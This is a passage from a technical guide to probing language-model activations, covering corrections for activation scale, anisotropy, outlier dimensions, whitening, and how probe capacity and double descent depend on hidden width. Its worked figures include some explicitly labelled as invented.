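The same paper's fine-tuning experiment also shows the problem. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on three sets of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three models. Raw critical noise was lowest for the model trained on repeated statements. Reblitz-Richardson at first treated this comparison as free of scale effects because it used matching layers and the models started from the same checkpoint. A later re-analysis measured activation sizes and computed critical noise from a formula instead of a list of noise levels.

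| Averages over layers | Repeated statements | The other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Activation RMS | 2.21 | 2.42 and 2.45 |
| Raw critical noise | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Normalised critical noise | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

Reblitz-Richardson reports that normalising reduced the estimated difference between the models trained on stories and those trained on repeated statements by about two thirds, from 1.34 to 0.44. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero.

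However, most of that fall is a change of units. Raw noise is measured in activation units and normalised noise in multiples of an RMS of about 2.4, so the conversion alone turns 1.34 into 0.56. Percentages give a fairer comparison: the model trained on repeated statements was 29% to 37% below the other two before normalising and 22% to 27% below them afterwards, so activation size explains a little over a quarter of the gap. That is much less than two thirds, but still a large effect for models whose average RMS differs by about 10%.

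Activation size can differ far more between matched layers of different architectures. In *LayerRoPE*, for example, the RMS differs tenfold between the two 1.3-billion-parameter models. A comparison across checkpoints or models should therefore correct for activation size even when it uses the same layer throughout.

### Choosing a correction

Researchers correct for size in several ways, and each discards something different.

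| Method | What it discards | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar per layer | The layer's overall size | Unequal variance between coordinates and directions |
| Unit length for each vector | Differences in length between examples | Unequal variance between coordinates and directions |
| The model's own normalisation layer | Differences in length between examples | Learned scale factors that change during training |
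| Standardising | Each coordinate's mean and variance | Correlations between coordinates |
| Tuning the penalty for each model | Nothing | Differences in step size |

Dividing by one scalar is the mildest change to the activations themselves. With $\mu$ as the mean training vector, it replaces each activation with

$$\tilde h = \frac{h-\mu}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Dd}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

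This undoes multiplication by $c$ exactly and preserves the relative distances between examples. Subtracting the mean matters because a few huge, almost constant coordinates can dominate a vector's length while contributing little variance (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026). Suppose two checkpoints both have a total RMS of 1, but a constant offset accounts for 99% of the mean squared activation at one and 50% at the other. The parts that vary between examples then have an RMS of 0.10 and 0.71. Dividing by the total RMS would leave that sevenfold difference in place, along with a fiftyfold difference in the strength of the penalty.

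The scalar should come from the same vectors the probe receives. If the probe uses every token in a text, it's best to leave out the first one. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured first-token vectors about 14 times as long as typical ones in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In a text of 100 tokens, one such vector raises the RMS over all tokens by 72%. Other measurements can be just as sensitive to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that excluding it widened the gap between the paper's measure of depth and its reference value from 24% to 41%.

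Scaling each vector to unit length also removes any information in the length. If the activations of two classes point in the same direction but one class has vectors twice as long, a linear probe can separate them only before this scaling. The loss may often be small. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* reports tightly concentrated lengths in seven models, though it used only 40 prompts per model. But length can be related to the property being probed, and Carmichael thought it important enough to control for when predicting a model's errors. Multiplying the unit vectors by $\sqrt d$ gives every vector an RMS of 1, so the coordinates don't shrink as models get wider.

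Using the model's own normalisation layer gives the probe the same input as the next layer. This is the right choice for testing what information is available to that layer, but it's less suitable for comparing checkpoints, because the normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that changes during training. In the small model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the gain on the largest coordinate fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, while the median gain at that layer ended at about 1.25. Conjecture found that Pythia's gains typically fell in the first layer and rose in later ones. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same residual stream and still give the probe differently scaled inputs. Leaving out the gains avoids this. Some models, such as OLMo-2, also have no such layer to use, because they don't normalise the inputs to their attention and feedforward blocks.

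Standardising corrects each coordinate separately, so a few large coordinates can't dominate the penalty, but it also makes small, noisy coordinates count as much as large ones. If a coordinate hardly varies in the training set, a slightly different test example can have an enormous value there after standardising, so it's safer to drop such coordinates or put a lower limit on the standard deviation. Standardising also requires estimating $2d$ numbers from the training data. With 200 examples and roughly normal values, each estimated standard deviation is off by about 5%.

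Tuning the penalty $\lambda$ needs no change to the activations. If the activations grow eightfold, multiplying $\lambda$ by 64 gives the same probe as before. Even this growth shifts the best value by almost two powers of ten, so the range of values to try has to be wide. If the best value is at either end, the range is too narrow. Tuning alone doesn't help a probe whose training stops after a fixed number of steps, and it doesn't correct critical noise at all.

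For most comparisons, a good main method is to subtract the mean, divide by one scalar for each layer and checkpoint, and choose $\lambda$ on validation data separately for each model and checkpoint. The range of $\lambda$ and the number of labels should be the same throughout. Repeating the analysis with standardised activations is a useful check. If the trend appears under only one of the two scaling methods, it depends on how variance is spread over the coordinates, and the report should give both results.

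A quick way to test whether a procedure is sensitive to activation size is to multiply all the activations from one checkpoint by 8 and rerun the whole procedure. Scaling doesn't change the information in the activations, so the score should stay the same, apart from small differences between random seeds. If it changes by more than that, a real difference in activation size between checkpoints could also change the score.

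### Fitting the correction on training data only

The mean, the scalar and the standard deviations are all part of the probe, so they should come from the training examples alone. Computing them on the full dataset leaks information about the test examples into the probe. The effect is usually small when the test set resembles the training set, but it can be much larger when the test set comes from a different source, because centring on both sources together can hide a shift that would have made the probe fail. Researchers have to recompute these values for each fold in cross-validation and for each checkpoint, though the training texts should stay the same across checkpoints.

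When a probe is frozen, whether to freeze its scaler too depends on what is being tested. If activations have grown by a factor of $c$, the old probe's output becomes $c\,w^\top h + b$. Its ranking of the examples, and so its AUROC, stays the same, but its accuracy can change because $b$ hasn't grown by the same factor. To test a deployed monitor, one should freeze the scaler with the probe, since the monitor would run that way after a model update. To test whether the property's direction has rotated, one should fit a new scaler on unlabelled training texts at the later checkpoint, so that a change in size doesn't look like a change in direction.

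## Correcting for anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number corrects their overall scale but not how they are distributed across directions. In most trained transformers, the activation vectors are anisotropic, meaning they share a direction or vary mostly along a few directions. Often a single coordinate, called an outlier dimension, has values far larger than the rest. Both features change during training and differ between models, and they can change a penalised probe's score even when the property is equally readable.

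### Measures of anisotropy disagree

Many papers report the mean cosine similarity, which is the average of $x^\top y/(\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert)$ over random pairs of token vectors. Other measures start from the covariance matrix of the centred activations. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal directions, and they give

$$\text{top share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

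The participation ratio equals $d$ when all variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance, so it can be used to estimate effective dimension. A common alternative is the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$.

These measures can differ widely, as two hypothetical layers of width 512 show. In the first, every activation is a shared mean plus noise that is equally strong in all directions, and the mean's squared length is nine times the total variance of the noise. Two activations share only the mean, so their cosine is about $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Subtracting the mean reduces it to 0. In the second layer, the mean is already zero, one coordinate has a variance of 1,000, and the other 511 each have a variance of 1. This layer's participation ratio is $1511^2/(1000^2+511) \approx 2.3$.

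| Measure | Layer with a shared mean | Layer with one large variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.9 | 0 |
| Top share | 0.2% | 66% |
| Participation ratio | 512 | 2.3 |
| Effective rank | 512 | 15.6 |

Only the first layer is anisotropic by mean cosine, and only the second is by the other measures. A probe can read more than two or three directions even when the effective dimension is 2.3. If two classes lie three standard deviations apart along any of the other 511 coordinates, the best linear probe classifies 93% of examples correctly.

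Some measures also depend on hidden width. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the popular score IsoScore$^\star$ is the participation ratio minus one, divided by $d-1$. A model whose activations vary equally along 100 directions therefore scores 0.19 at width 512 and 0.02 at width 5,120. The paper also points out that the score depends only on the variances, not on which directions have them, so it can't show whether a given property lies in a high-variance or low-variance direction.

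In real models, a high mean cosine can come from very few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which all have 768-dimensional representations. In two of XLNet's layers, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the mean cosine. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed without one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original similarities.

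### How anisotropy changes during training

Activations are somewhat anisotropic even before training, so a checkpoint at step 0 needs the same measurements as later ones. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) passed random embeddings through an untrained BERT layer and found that the mean cosine was slightly higher in the output than in the input. They also found high mean cosines in character-based and audio models, including values of at least 0.2 at every layer of every speech model. This is evidence against the older theory that rare tokens are the only cause of anisotropy.

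Early in training, activations collapse towards each other. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports very similar last-layer vectors at early checkpoints of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models generated the input tokens themselves, and early checkpoints tend to repeat tokens, so repeated input may explain part of the similarity. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapse on ordinary web text too. In Pythia and OLMo-2, effective rank fell while the learning rate was warming up, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. Pythia's warm-up lasts about 3 billion tokens, or 1,400 steps, so most of the closely spaced early checkpoints probably fall within the collapse.

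*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured the top share in Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B. The share rose during training and then levelled off, and in trained decoders it was highest in the middle layers. The paper also estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill $m$ dimensions evenly, the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first with probability $\mu^{-m}$, so the observed distances can be used to solve for $m$. Averaged over layers, this estimate rose sharply at first and declined later. The top share and the intrinsic dimension can rise together because the top share depends on the overall spread of the vectors, while the intrinsic dimension depends on small neighbourhoods.

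Bernas and colleagues report numbers for an encoder, EuroBERT-210M, and two decoders. The table compares the earliest and latest checkpoint ranges, which for Pythia are steps 10,000–22,000 and 126,000–138,000.

| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Intrinsic dimension | Directions needed for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-210M | First | 166.7 → 196.9 | 54.6 → 67.5 | 76 → 93 |
| EuroBERT-210M | Middle | 164.0 → 7.2 | 52.1 → 34.1 | 25 → 1 |
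| EuroBERT-210M | Last | 210.7 → 119.3 | 60.6 → 45.5 | 56 → 34 |
| Pythia-410M | First | 141.5 → 128.0 | 52.2 → 44.9 | 88 → 96 |
| Pythia-410M | Middle | 261.4 → 204.4 | 76.5 → 68.0 | over 100 |
| Pythia-410M | Last | 4.4 → 2.2 | 16.1 → 11.6 | 1 → 1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | First | 119.2 → 87.6 | 46.8 → 43.7 | 49 → 53 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Middle | 235.4 → 213.8 | 73.4 → 63.8 | over 100 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Last | 30.5 → 1.9 | 30.4 → 15.3 | 1 → 1 |

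Even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. In the first layer of both decoders, effective rank fell while the number of directions needed for 70% of the variance rose. Bernas and colleagues write that intrinsic dimension stays well below effective rank throughout, but in the last layer of both decoders, intrinsic dimension ends five to eight times higher than effective rank. These measurements were taken inside the feedforward blocks, after decomposing them into "concept" directions, so the values may not carry over to the residual stream.

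Researchers disagree about whether Pythia is anisotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024) argue in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models learn a final normalisation that makes their representations isotropic. This may be compatible with the rising top share in Pythia-2.8B, because Razzhigaev and colleagues measured it at the internal layers. Any claim that one checkpoint is more anisotropic than another should specify the measure and the layer.

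### Massive activations

The most extreme outliers are called massive activations. Sun and colleagues, as quoted by McClendon and colleagues, define them as values above 100 that are also at least 1,000 times the layer's median. They usually occur at the first token, which attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon and colleagues instead track the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median.

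The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise even while the largest activation shrinks. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, the ratio climbed to about 400 over 40,000 steps. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000, but the median was falling faster. In Pythia-410M, the ratio had largely settled by step 10,000, but the three largest coordinates' share of the first token's squared length still grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. The ratio also tends to be higher in larger Pythia models.

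The outlier coordinates differ from run to run. Three Pythia-410M models trained with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three. In the default run, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000. A list of outlier coordinates from one model therefore can't be reused for another, and a list from a late checkpoint may not fit a very early one.

A single massive activation can dominate statistics computed over all tokens. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 100 tokens and varies around zero with a variance of 1 at the others, its variance over all 100 is about 9,900. In a layer of width 1,024 whose other coordinates have a variance of 1, that coordinate accounts for 91% of the total variance, an effect that disappears when the first token is left out.

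### Which probes are affected

A linear probe with no penalty, enough data and full training gets the same score however the variance is spread. Most other probes don't.

Dividing by one scalar can even cause problems when the probe has an L2 penalty. Suppose the large variance in the layer with one outlier grows from 1,000 to 100,000 between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. The mean variance per coordinate then grows 67-fold, so after scaling, the penalty on using any other coordinate is 67 times stronger. Choosing $\lambda$ separately at each checkpoint can compensate for this, but the penalty on using the outlier is then 100 times weaker than before, which makes overfitting to it easier.

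Briefly trained probes underfit low-variance directions. For a squared-error loss, gradient descent diverges if its step size exceeds $2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest variance along any direction, so a variance of 1,000 requires a step size below 0.002. At a step size of 0.001, each step removes 0.1% of the remaining error along a direction with a variance of 1, so removing 90% of the error takes about 2,300 steps. Adam adapts its step size to each coordinate, which helps when the outlier is a single coordinate but much less when the high-variance direction combines many coordinates.

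A difference-of-means probe uses the average activation of one class minus that of the other as its weights, without adjusting for variance. Suppose there are 100 training examples per class in the same layer, and the classes are 3 apart along one ordinary coordinate. They don't differ along the outlier, but chance separates their averages there by about $\sqrt{1000/100 + 1000/100} \approx 4.5$. The probe's output then has a standard deviation of roughly $4.5 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 141$ within each class, while its class averages are only $3 \times 3 = 9$ apart. The probe's accuracy is about 51%, compared with 85% without the outlier.

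Nearest-neighbour probes, such as the one Kaplan and colleagues used on split words, have the same weakness because the outlier dimension accounts for two thirds of the average squared distance between examples. Cosine-based probes are sensitive to a shared mean as well as to outlier dimensions.

### Centring and standardising

Subtracting the training mean $\mu$ makes little difference to a linear probe with an unpenalized constant $b$, but it can change cosines a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it improved the agreement between word-vector cosines and human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions have high variance as well as a large mean.

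Standardising worked best of the methods tested, improving agreement with the human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It also mostly removed an apparent decline towards the last layers, which earlier researchers had attributed to those layers specialising for the training task. A few outlier coordinates had produced a false trend across depth, and such coordinates could also produce one across checkpoints.

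Standardising each coordinate corrects an outlier direction only if that direction lines up with a coordinate axis. Suppose a 512-dimensional representation has a variance of 1,000 along a direction that mixes all the coordinates equally, and a variance of 1 along every direction orthogonal to it. Each coordinate then has a variance of $1 + 999/512 \approx 2.95$, so standardising divides them all by the same number, and the outlier direction still has 1,000 times the variance of the others.

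Massive activations can cause the opposite problem. The coordinate that is 1,000 at every hundredth token has a standard deviation of about 100, and dividing by that standard deviation shrinks the variation at ordinary tokens to 0.01. A penalised probe can then barely use that variation. This is another reason to leave out the first token.

Standardising can also shrink the signal from the property being probed. In the difference-of-means example, the gap between the classes raises the total variance of the useful coordinate from 1 to 3.25. Dividing by the total standard deviation therefore shrinks this coordinate relative to the 510 uninformative ones, and accuracy reaches only 66%. Dividing by the within-class standard deviation instead raises accuracy to 85%. The problem is much smaller when a property is spread thinly over many coordinates.

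### Removing components or coordinates

Another method removes the directions with the most variance. One centres the activations, finds the top $k$ principal directions on training data, puts them in the columns of a matrix $V_k$, and computes

$$h' = (h-\mu) - V_k V_k^\top (h-\mu).$$

Mu and Viswanath, who proposed this method for word vectors, suggested setting $k$ to about $d/100$, which is 5 in Pythia-70M and 51 in the 12B model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing seven directions helped in most layers but left RoBERTa's final layer with poor agreement. Removing only one direction worked better in that layer, and no value of $k$ helped much in GPT-2's final layer.

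Li and colleagues tested how much models depend on these directions by measuring accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. Pythia-6.9B scored 89.6% normally, 89.3% without its top 10 directions and 90.6% without its top 50. It scored 20.2% with only the top 10 and 32.7% with only the top 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The other five models gave similar results. These results support only the claim that the top 50 directions are neither sufficient nor necessary for this task, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the full spectrum is necessary. They are also a reason not to keep only a few top components when giving models of different widths the same number of probe inputs.

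For another property, the top directions might be essential. A gap of $g$ between two equally common classes adds $g^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the gap grows from 4 to 10 noise standard deviations during training, while the largest variance in any other direction stays at 10. The variance along the property's direction, including the noise variance of 1, is then 5 at the early checkpoint and 26 at the late one. Removing the top component leaves the property intact at the early checkpoint, where a probe gets 98% accuracy, but deletes it at the late one, where the probe drops to chance. This method is therefore more likely to remove a property that is strongly represented. Finding the principal directions on general text instead of the probing dataset reduces the risk, because the probed classes usually cause less of the variance in general text.

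Dropping outlier coordinates carries a similar risk. The outliers that Timkey and van Schijndel examined responded strongly to full stops and to the first position, so dropping them could hurt a probe for sentence boundaries or position. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the ones that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but a larger effect on BERT's. Since the outlier coordinates differ between models, a comparison should apply the same rule to every model, such as dropping each coordinate with more than 100 times the median variance, and report how many coordinates it removes from each.

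Clipping limits each coordinate to a range, such as its 0.1st to 99.9th percentiles on the training data. This keeps ordinary variation but loses information in the extreme values. Because clipping is nonlinear, a linear probe on clipped activations is not strictly a linear probe on the original ones.

### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations. With $\hat\Sigma$ as the estimated covariance matrix, it computes

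$$z = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu),$$

which divides each principal direction by its own standard deviation. If two checkpoints differ only by an invertible linear map, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, which an L2-penalised probe ignores. None of the other corrections achieves this. However, whitening also hides real changes in ease of extraction, because it treats a direction with almost no variance as if it were as prominent as any other.

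The main difficulty is estimating the covariance. From 1,000 labelled examples, at least 4,121 of the 5,120 directions in Pythia-12B have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and whitening would divide by it. Having more examples than coordinates isn't enough either. When the data are Gaussian and all true variances equal 1, the estimates from $D$ examples spread over roughly

$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/D}\right)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/D}\right)^2 .$$

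Whitening treats the lowest variance estimates as accurate and scales those directions up. With 6,000 examples, it multiplies the worst-affected direction by 1.4 in Pythia-70M and by 13 in the 12B model, although neither model's activations needed correction. On new examples, this scaling only amplifies noise, and it does so much more in the wider model. Larger models could therefore do worse in a size comparison for this reason alone.

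The covariance doesn't depend on labels, so one can estimate it on a much larger set of unlabelled texts of the same kind. Shrinkage also helps. It replaces the estimate with

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is full whitening, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the same as centring and dividing by one scalar. In the 12B example, $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the worst multiplication from 13 to about 3. The best $\alpha$ depends on the number of examples and the width, so it should be chosen on validation data for each model, from the same list of values.

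Shrinkage works less well when an outlier dimension has very large variance. The outlier inflates the average variance $\tau$, and adding even a tenth of $\tau$ to every direction can be much larger than the ordinary variances. Dropping the outlier first, or using the median variance as $\tau$, avoids this.

Whitening can lower a probe's score even when the covariance estimate is perfect. If a property lies in high-variance directions, a weight penalty steers a probe on unwhitened activations away from the noisy, low-variance directions. Whitening removes that advantage, so a probe trained on few labels is more likely to fit noise.

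### Does anisotropy harm representations?

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a defect. Timkey and van Schijndel show that it can make cosine similarity almost meaningless, and Godey and colleagues cite several methods for reducing it that improved results on downstream tasks. But in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested methods for making transformers isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. They suggest that the models have little to gain because their activations are already isotropic within small regions.

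Some anisotropy may be useful. Bernas and colleagues cite Mickus and colleagues, who argue that strict isotropy can conflict with clustering and linear classification. This is because, as in the class-gap example, separating two classes more widely adds variance along the line between them. Bernas and colleagues also cite Rudman and Eickhoff, who found that keeping or increasing anisotropy during training often improved performance. Li and colleagues report that task performance improves markedly as effective rank falls late in training, but many other things change over the same period, so this is weak evidence that the fall causes the improvement.

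The two sides partly measure different things. The evidence that anisotropy is harmful is strongest for methods that compare raw vectors by cosine or distance. A trained layer or a well-fitted linear probe can give outliers small weights, so anisotropy need not remove any information it could use. For probe comparisons, anisotropy is therefore mainly a source of measurement error, and making the activations isotropic doesn't improve them.

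### Reporting both versions

Each correction can create a trend as well as remove one, so a comparison should report results with and without it. For a linear probe, the uncorrected version can use the usual preprocessing, which centres the activations and divides them by a single scalar, with $\lambda$ tuned for each model. A good corrected version uses shrinkage whitening, with the covariance estimated from unlabelled text. For nearest-neighbour and cosine-based probes, standardised activations are better for the main results, with raw activations reported for comparison.

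These invented results show why both versions are useful:

| Preparation | Step 4,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and divided by one scalar | 76% | 88% |
| Shrinkage whitening | 87% | 89% |

The first row suggests that the model learned most of the property after step 4,000. The second row shows that a linear probe could already read the property nearly as well at step 4,000 as it could later, but from directions with little variance. Later training made those directions more prominent. This change could matter to anyone using a simple monitor, but it doesn't show that the property emerged late.

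If the correction lowers a probe's score, it may have removed information about the property. A quick way to check is to train a probe on only the removed components or coordinates. If that probe performs well above chance on held-out examples, the lower score reflects the correction and is weak evidence about the model.

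## Keeping probe capacity equal when hidden width changes

Scaling and whitening don't change how many coordinates a probe receives. A yes-or-no linear probe has 513 parameters on Pythia-70M and 5,121 on Pythia-12B. If the wider activations were just the narrower ones plus 4,608 coordinates of random noise, a probe on them could match the narrower probe exactly by giving the noise zero weight, or it could use the noise to fit its training labels more closely. The probe on the wider model therefore has a larger capacity, meaning it can fit a wider range of labellings, even though both probes are linear.

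### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

The standard result on capacity is a counting theorem that researchers usually cite from a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had given it a year earlier and credited several others with proofs. Take $D$ points with $d$ coordinates each, in general position, which means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. There are $2^D$ ways to sort the points into two classes. A flat boundary through the origin can separate

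$$C(D,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{D-1}{k}$$

of them.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $D$ points extends to at least one separable labelling of $D+1$ points. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because tilting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(D,d-1)$ labellings, and

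$$C(D+1,d) = C(D,d) + C(D,d-1).$$

Dividing $C(D,d)$ by $2^D$ gives the chance that a random labelling is separable, which equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $D-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 2,000 examples there are 1,999 tosses, which give 999.5 heads on average with a standard deviation of 22.4. The chance of separability at a width of 512 is therefore the chance that the number of heads is more than 20 standard deviations below average, while at a width of 1024 it is the chance that the number is at most about one standard deviation above average.

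| Hidden width | Pythia models | Chance that 2,000 random labels are separable | Random training labels that least squares gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70M | practically 0 | 72% |
| 768 | 160M | practically 0 | 79% |
| 1024 | 410M | 0.86 | 85% |
| 2048 and above | 1B to 12B | 1 | 100% |

(The probe's constant $b$ acts as one extra coordinate, which raises 0.86 to 0.87.) The chance rises abruptly, from 1% at a width of about 950 to 99% at about 1,050. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight, which is 2,048 examples for Pythia-410M.

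A probe can memorise a lot even when it can't separate the classes perfectly. The last column shows this for a probe that minimises squared error, using the approximation $\Phi\big(\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\big)$ with $q = d/D$. At width 1024 a separating boundary usually exists, but least squares doesn't optimise for one. An unpenalised logistic probe would reach one if trained for long enough.

From the 1B model upwards, a probe can reach 100% accuracy on 2,000 training labels whether they describe a real property or are random, so training accuracy is useless for comparing widths.

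The theorem overstates the capacity of some real probes. If the activations lie exactly in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, $r$ replaces $d$ in the formula. If they lie only close to such a subspace, the formula still uses $d$, but many of the separating boundaries need very large weights, which a weight penalty rules out.

### Why test accuracy need not rise

Every probe in the table scores 50% on new examples with random labels, because random labels can't be predicted from the hidden states. With real labels, a wider model's extra coordinates help if they make the property easier to decode. Otherwise, they mostly give the probe more noise to fit.

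Cover also calculated how well a separable training set determines the class of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if some boundaries that separate the training set put it in one class and others put it in the other. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the chance of ambiguity is $C(D,d)/C(D,d+1)$. For 2,000 training examples, this is 34% at width 512, 62% at 768, 99% at 1024 and 100% at 2048. At the two larger widths, a perfect fit to the training set therefore gives almost no information about the class of a new example. These figures are too pessimistic for real properties, because Cover did not account for the fact that classes tend to cluster and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them.

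Memorisation can push test accuracy below 50%. Suppose a balanced dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If a random split puts all five true statements and three false ones in the training set, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to treat "India" as a sign of truth will tend to get both wrong. A wider probe can learn more of these accidental associations, so a below-chance score in one model may come from the split.

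### How a fixed label budget can produce a dip at one size

Test accuracy can also fall sharply at one width and recover at larger ones. Suppose that a model's coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance one, and that the property is a numerical score that depends linearly on them. The training labels equal this score plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. When $D > d+1$, unpenalised least squares adds an average of

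$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{D-d-1}$$

to the squared error on new examples. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Breiman and Freedman with deriving the risk in this regime.

If the model has more coordinates than there are examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), gradient descent from a suitable starting point tends towards the shortest of them. When $d > D+1$, that solution adds

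$$\sigma^2\,\frac{D}{d-D-1}$$

from noise and also misses a share $1 - D/d$ of the signal's variance.

The next table gives the factor multiplying $\sigma^2$ for 2,000 examples. The accuracy columns show how often the probe correctly predicts whether the noise-free score is positive. These accuracies are large-sample approximations for an invented property whose signal and label noise have equal variance.

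| Hidden width | Pythia models | Noise multiplier | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 70M | 0.34 | 83% | 84% |
| 768 | 160M | 0.62 | 79% | 80% |
| 1024 | 410M | 1.05 | 75% | 78% |
| 2048 | 1B, 1.4B | 43 | 55% | 71% |
| 2560 | 2.8B | 3.6 | 62% | 69% |
| 4096 | 6.9B | 0.95 | 63% | 65% |
| 5120 | 12B | 0.64 | 63% | 64% |

Without a weight penalty, the property seems to almost disappear in the 1B and 1.4B models and then partly return in larger ones, even though it is equally present in all of them by construction. This happens because at width 2048 the probe has barely enough weights to fit all 2,000 labels, including their noise. To fit them, it has to put huge weights on directions along which the training examples hardly vary. In a wider model, many different sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the set with the smallest norm has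 much smaller weights.

This pattern is called double descent because test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as inputs are added. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) proves for two simple models that the error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Duin with the first double descent curves on real-world data, for a classifier equivalent to minimum-norm least squares.

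The model size at which the dip appears depends on the number of labels. With 1,000 labels it would appear at Pythia-410M, and with 4,000 at Pythia-6.9B. Adding labels can therefore make a probe worse. At width 2048, the multiplier is 0.96 with 1,000 labels, 43 with 2,000 and 1.05 with 4,000. A researcher who finds a dip at one model size can halve and double the number of labels. If the dip moves to another model, it comes from the probe.

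A tuned penalty removes the dip. Least squares divides by the variance of the training examples along each direction, and the penalty adds $\lambda$ to that variance before dividing, so directions with almost no variance no longer get huge weights. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) cites earlier work showing that optimally penalised regression has no double descent. It also notes that, in the standard linear model, changing the penalty's strength doesn't move the peak in test error. A penalty that is too weak can therefore leave a smaller dip at the same model.

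Accuracy still falls from 84% to 64% in the tuned column. The wider probe has more weights to estimate from the same 2,000 labels, and in this example every coordinate varies equally. In real activations, most of the variation is usually along fewer directions, so the fall should often be smaller, but it could still hide an improvement with model size.

These calculations don't transfer exactly to every probe. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* suggests that some losses may not produce the peak. An unpenalised logistic probe changes behaviour at the width where the training set becomes separable. That width is near 1,000 for 2,000 random labels and usually smaller for real labels. *Multiple Descent* (2020) describes results in which the covariance of the features adds another peak, so anisotropic activations may show more than one. Unlabelled data isn't a reliable fix, because it sometimes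 made the peak worse in the classifiers that *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* reviews.

### Why equal parameter counts don't mean equal capacity

With a penalty, a better measure of capacity than the number of weights is the effective degrees of freedom. For penalised least squares with plenty of examples, this is

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance along principal direction $i$. A direction with much more variance than $\lambda$ counts as nearly one, and a direction with much less counts as nearly zero.

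Suppose a narrow model has 512 directions of variance 1, and a wide one has 100 directions of variance 1 and 5,020 of variance 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probe on the narrow model has 465 effective degrees of freedom and the probe on the wide model has 141. The wide model's probe has less capacity even though it has ten times as many weights. Whitening would give it more capacity than the narrow model's probe, because all 5,120 directions would then have equal variance.

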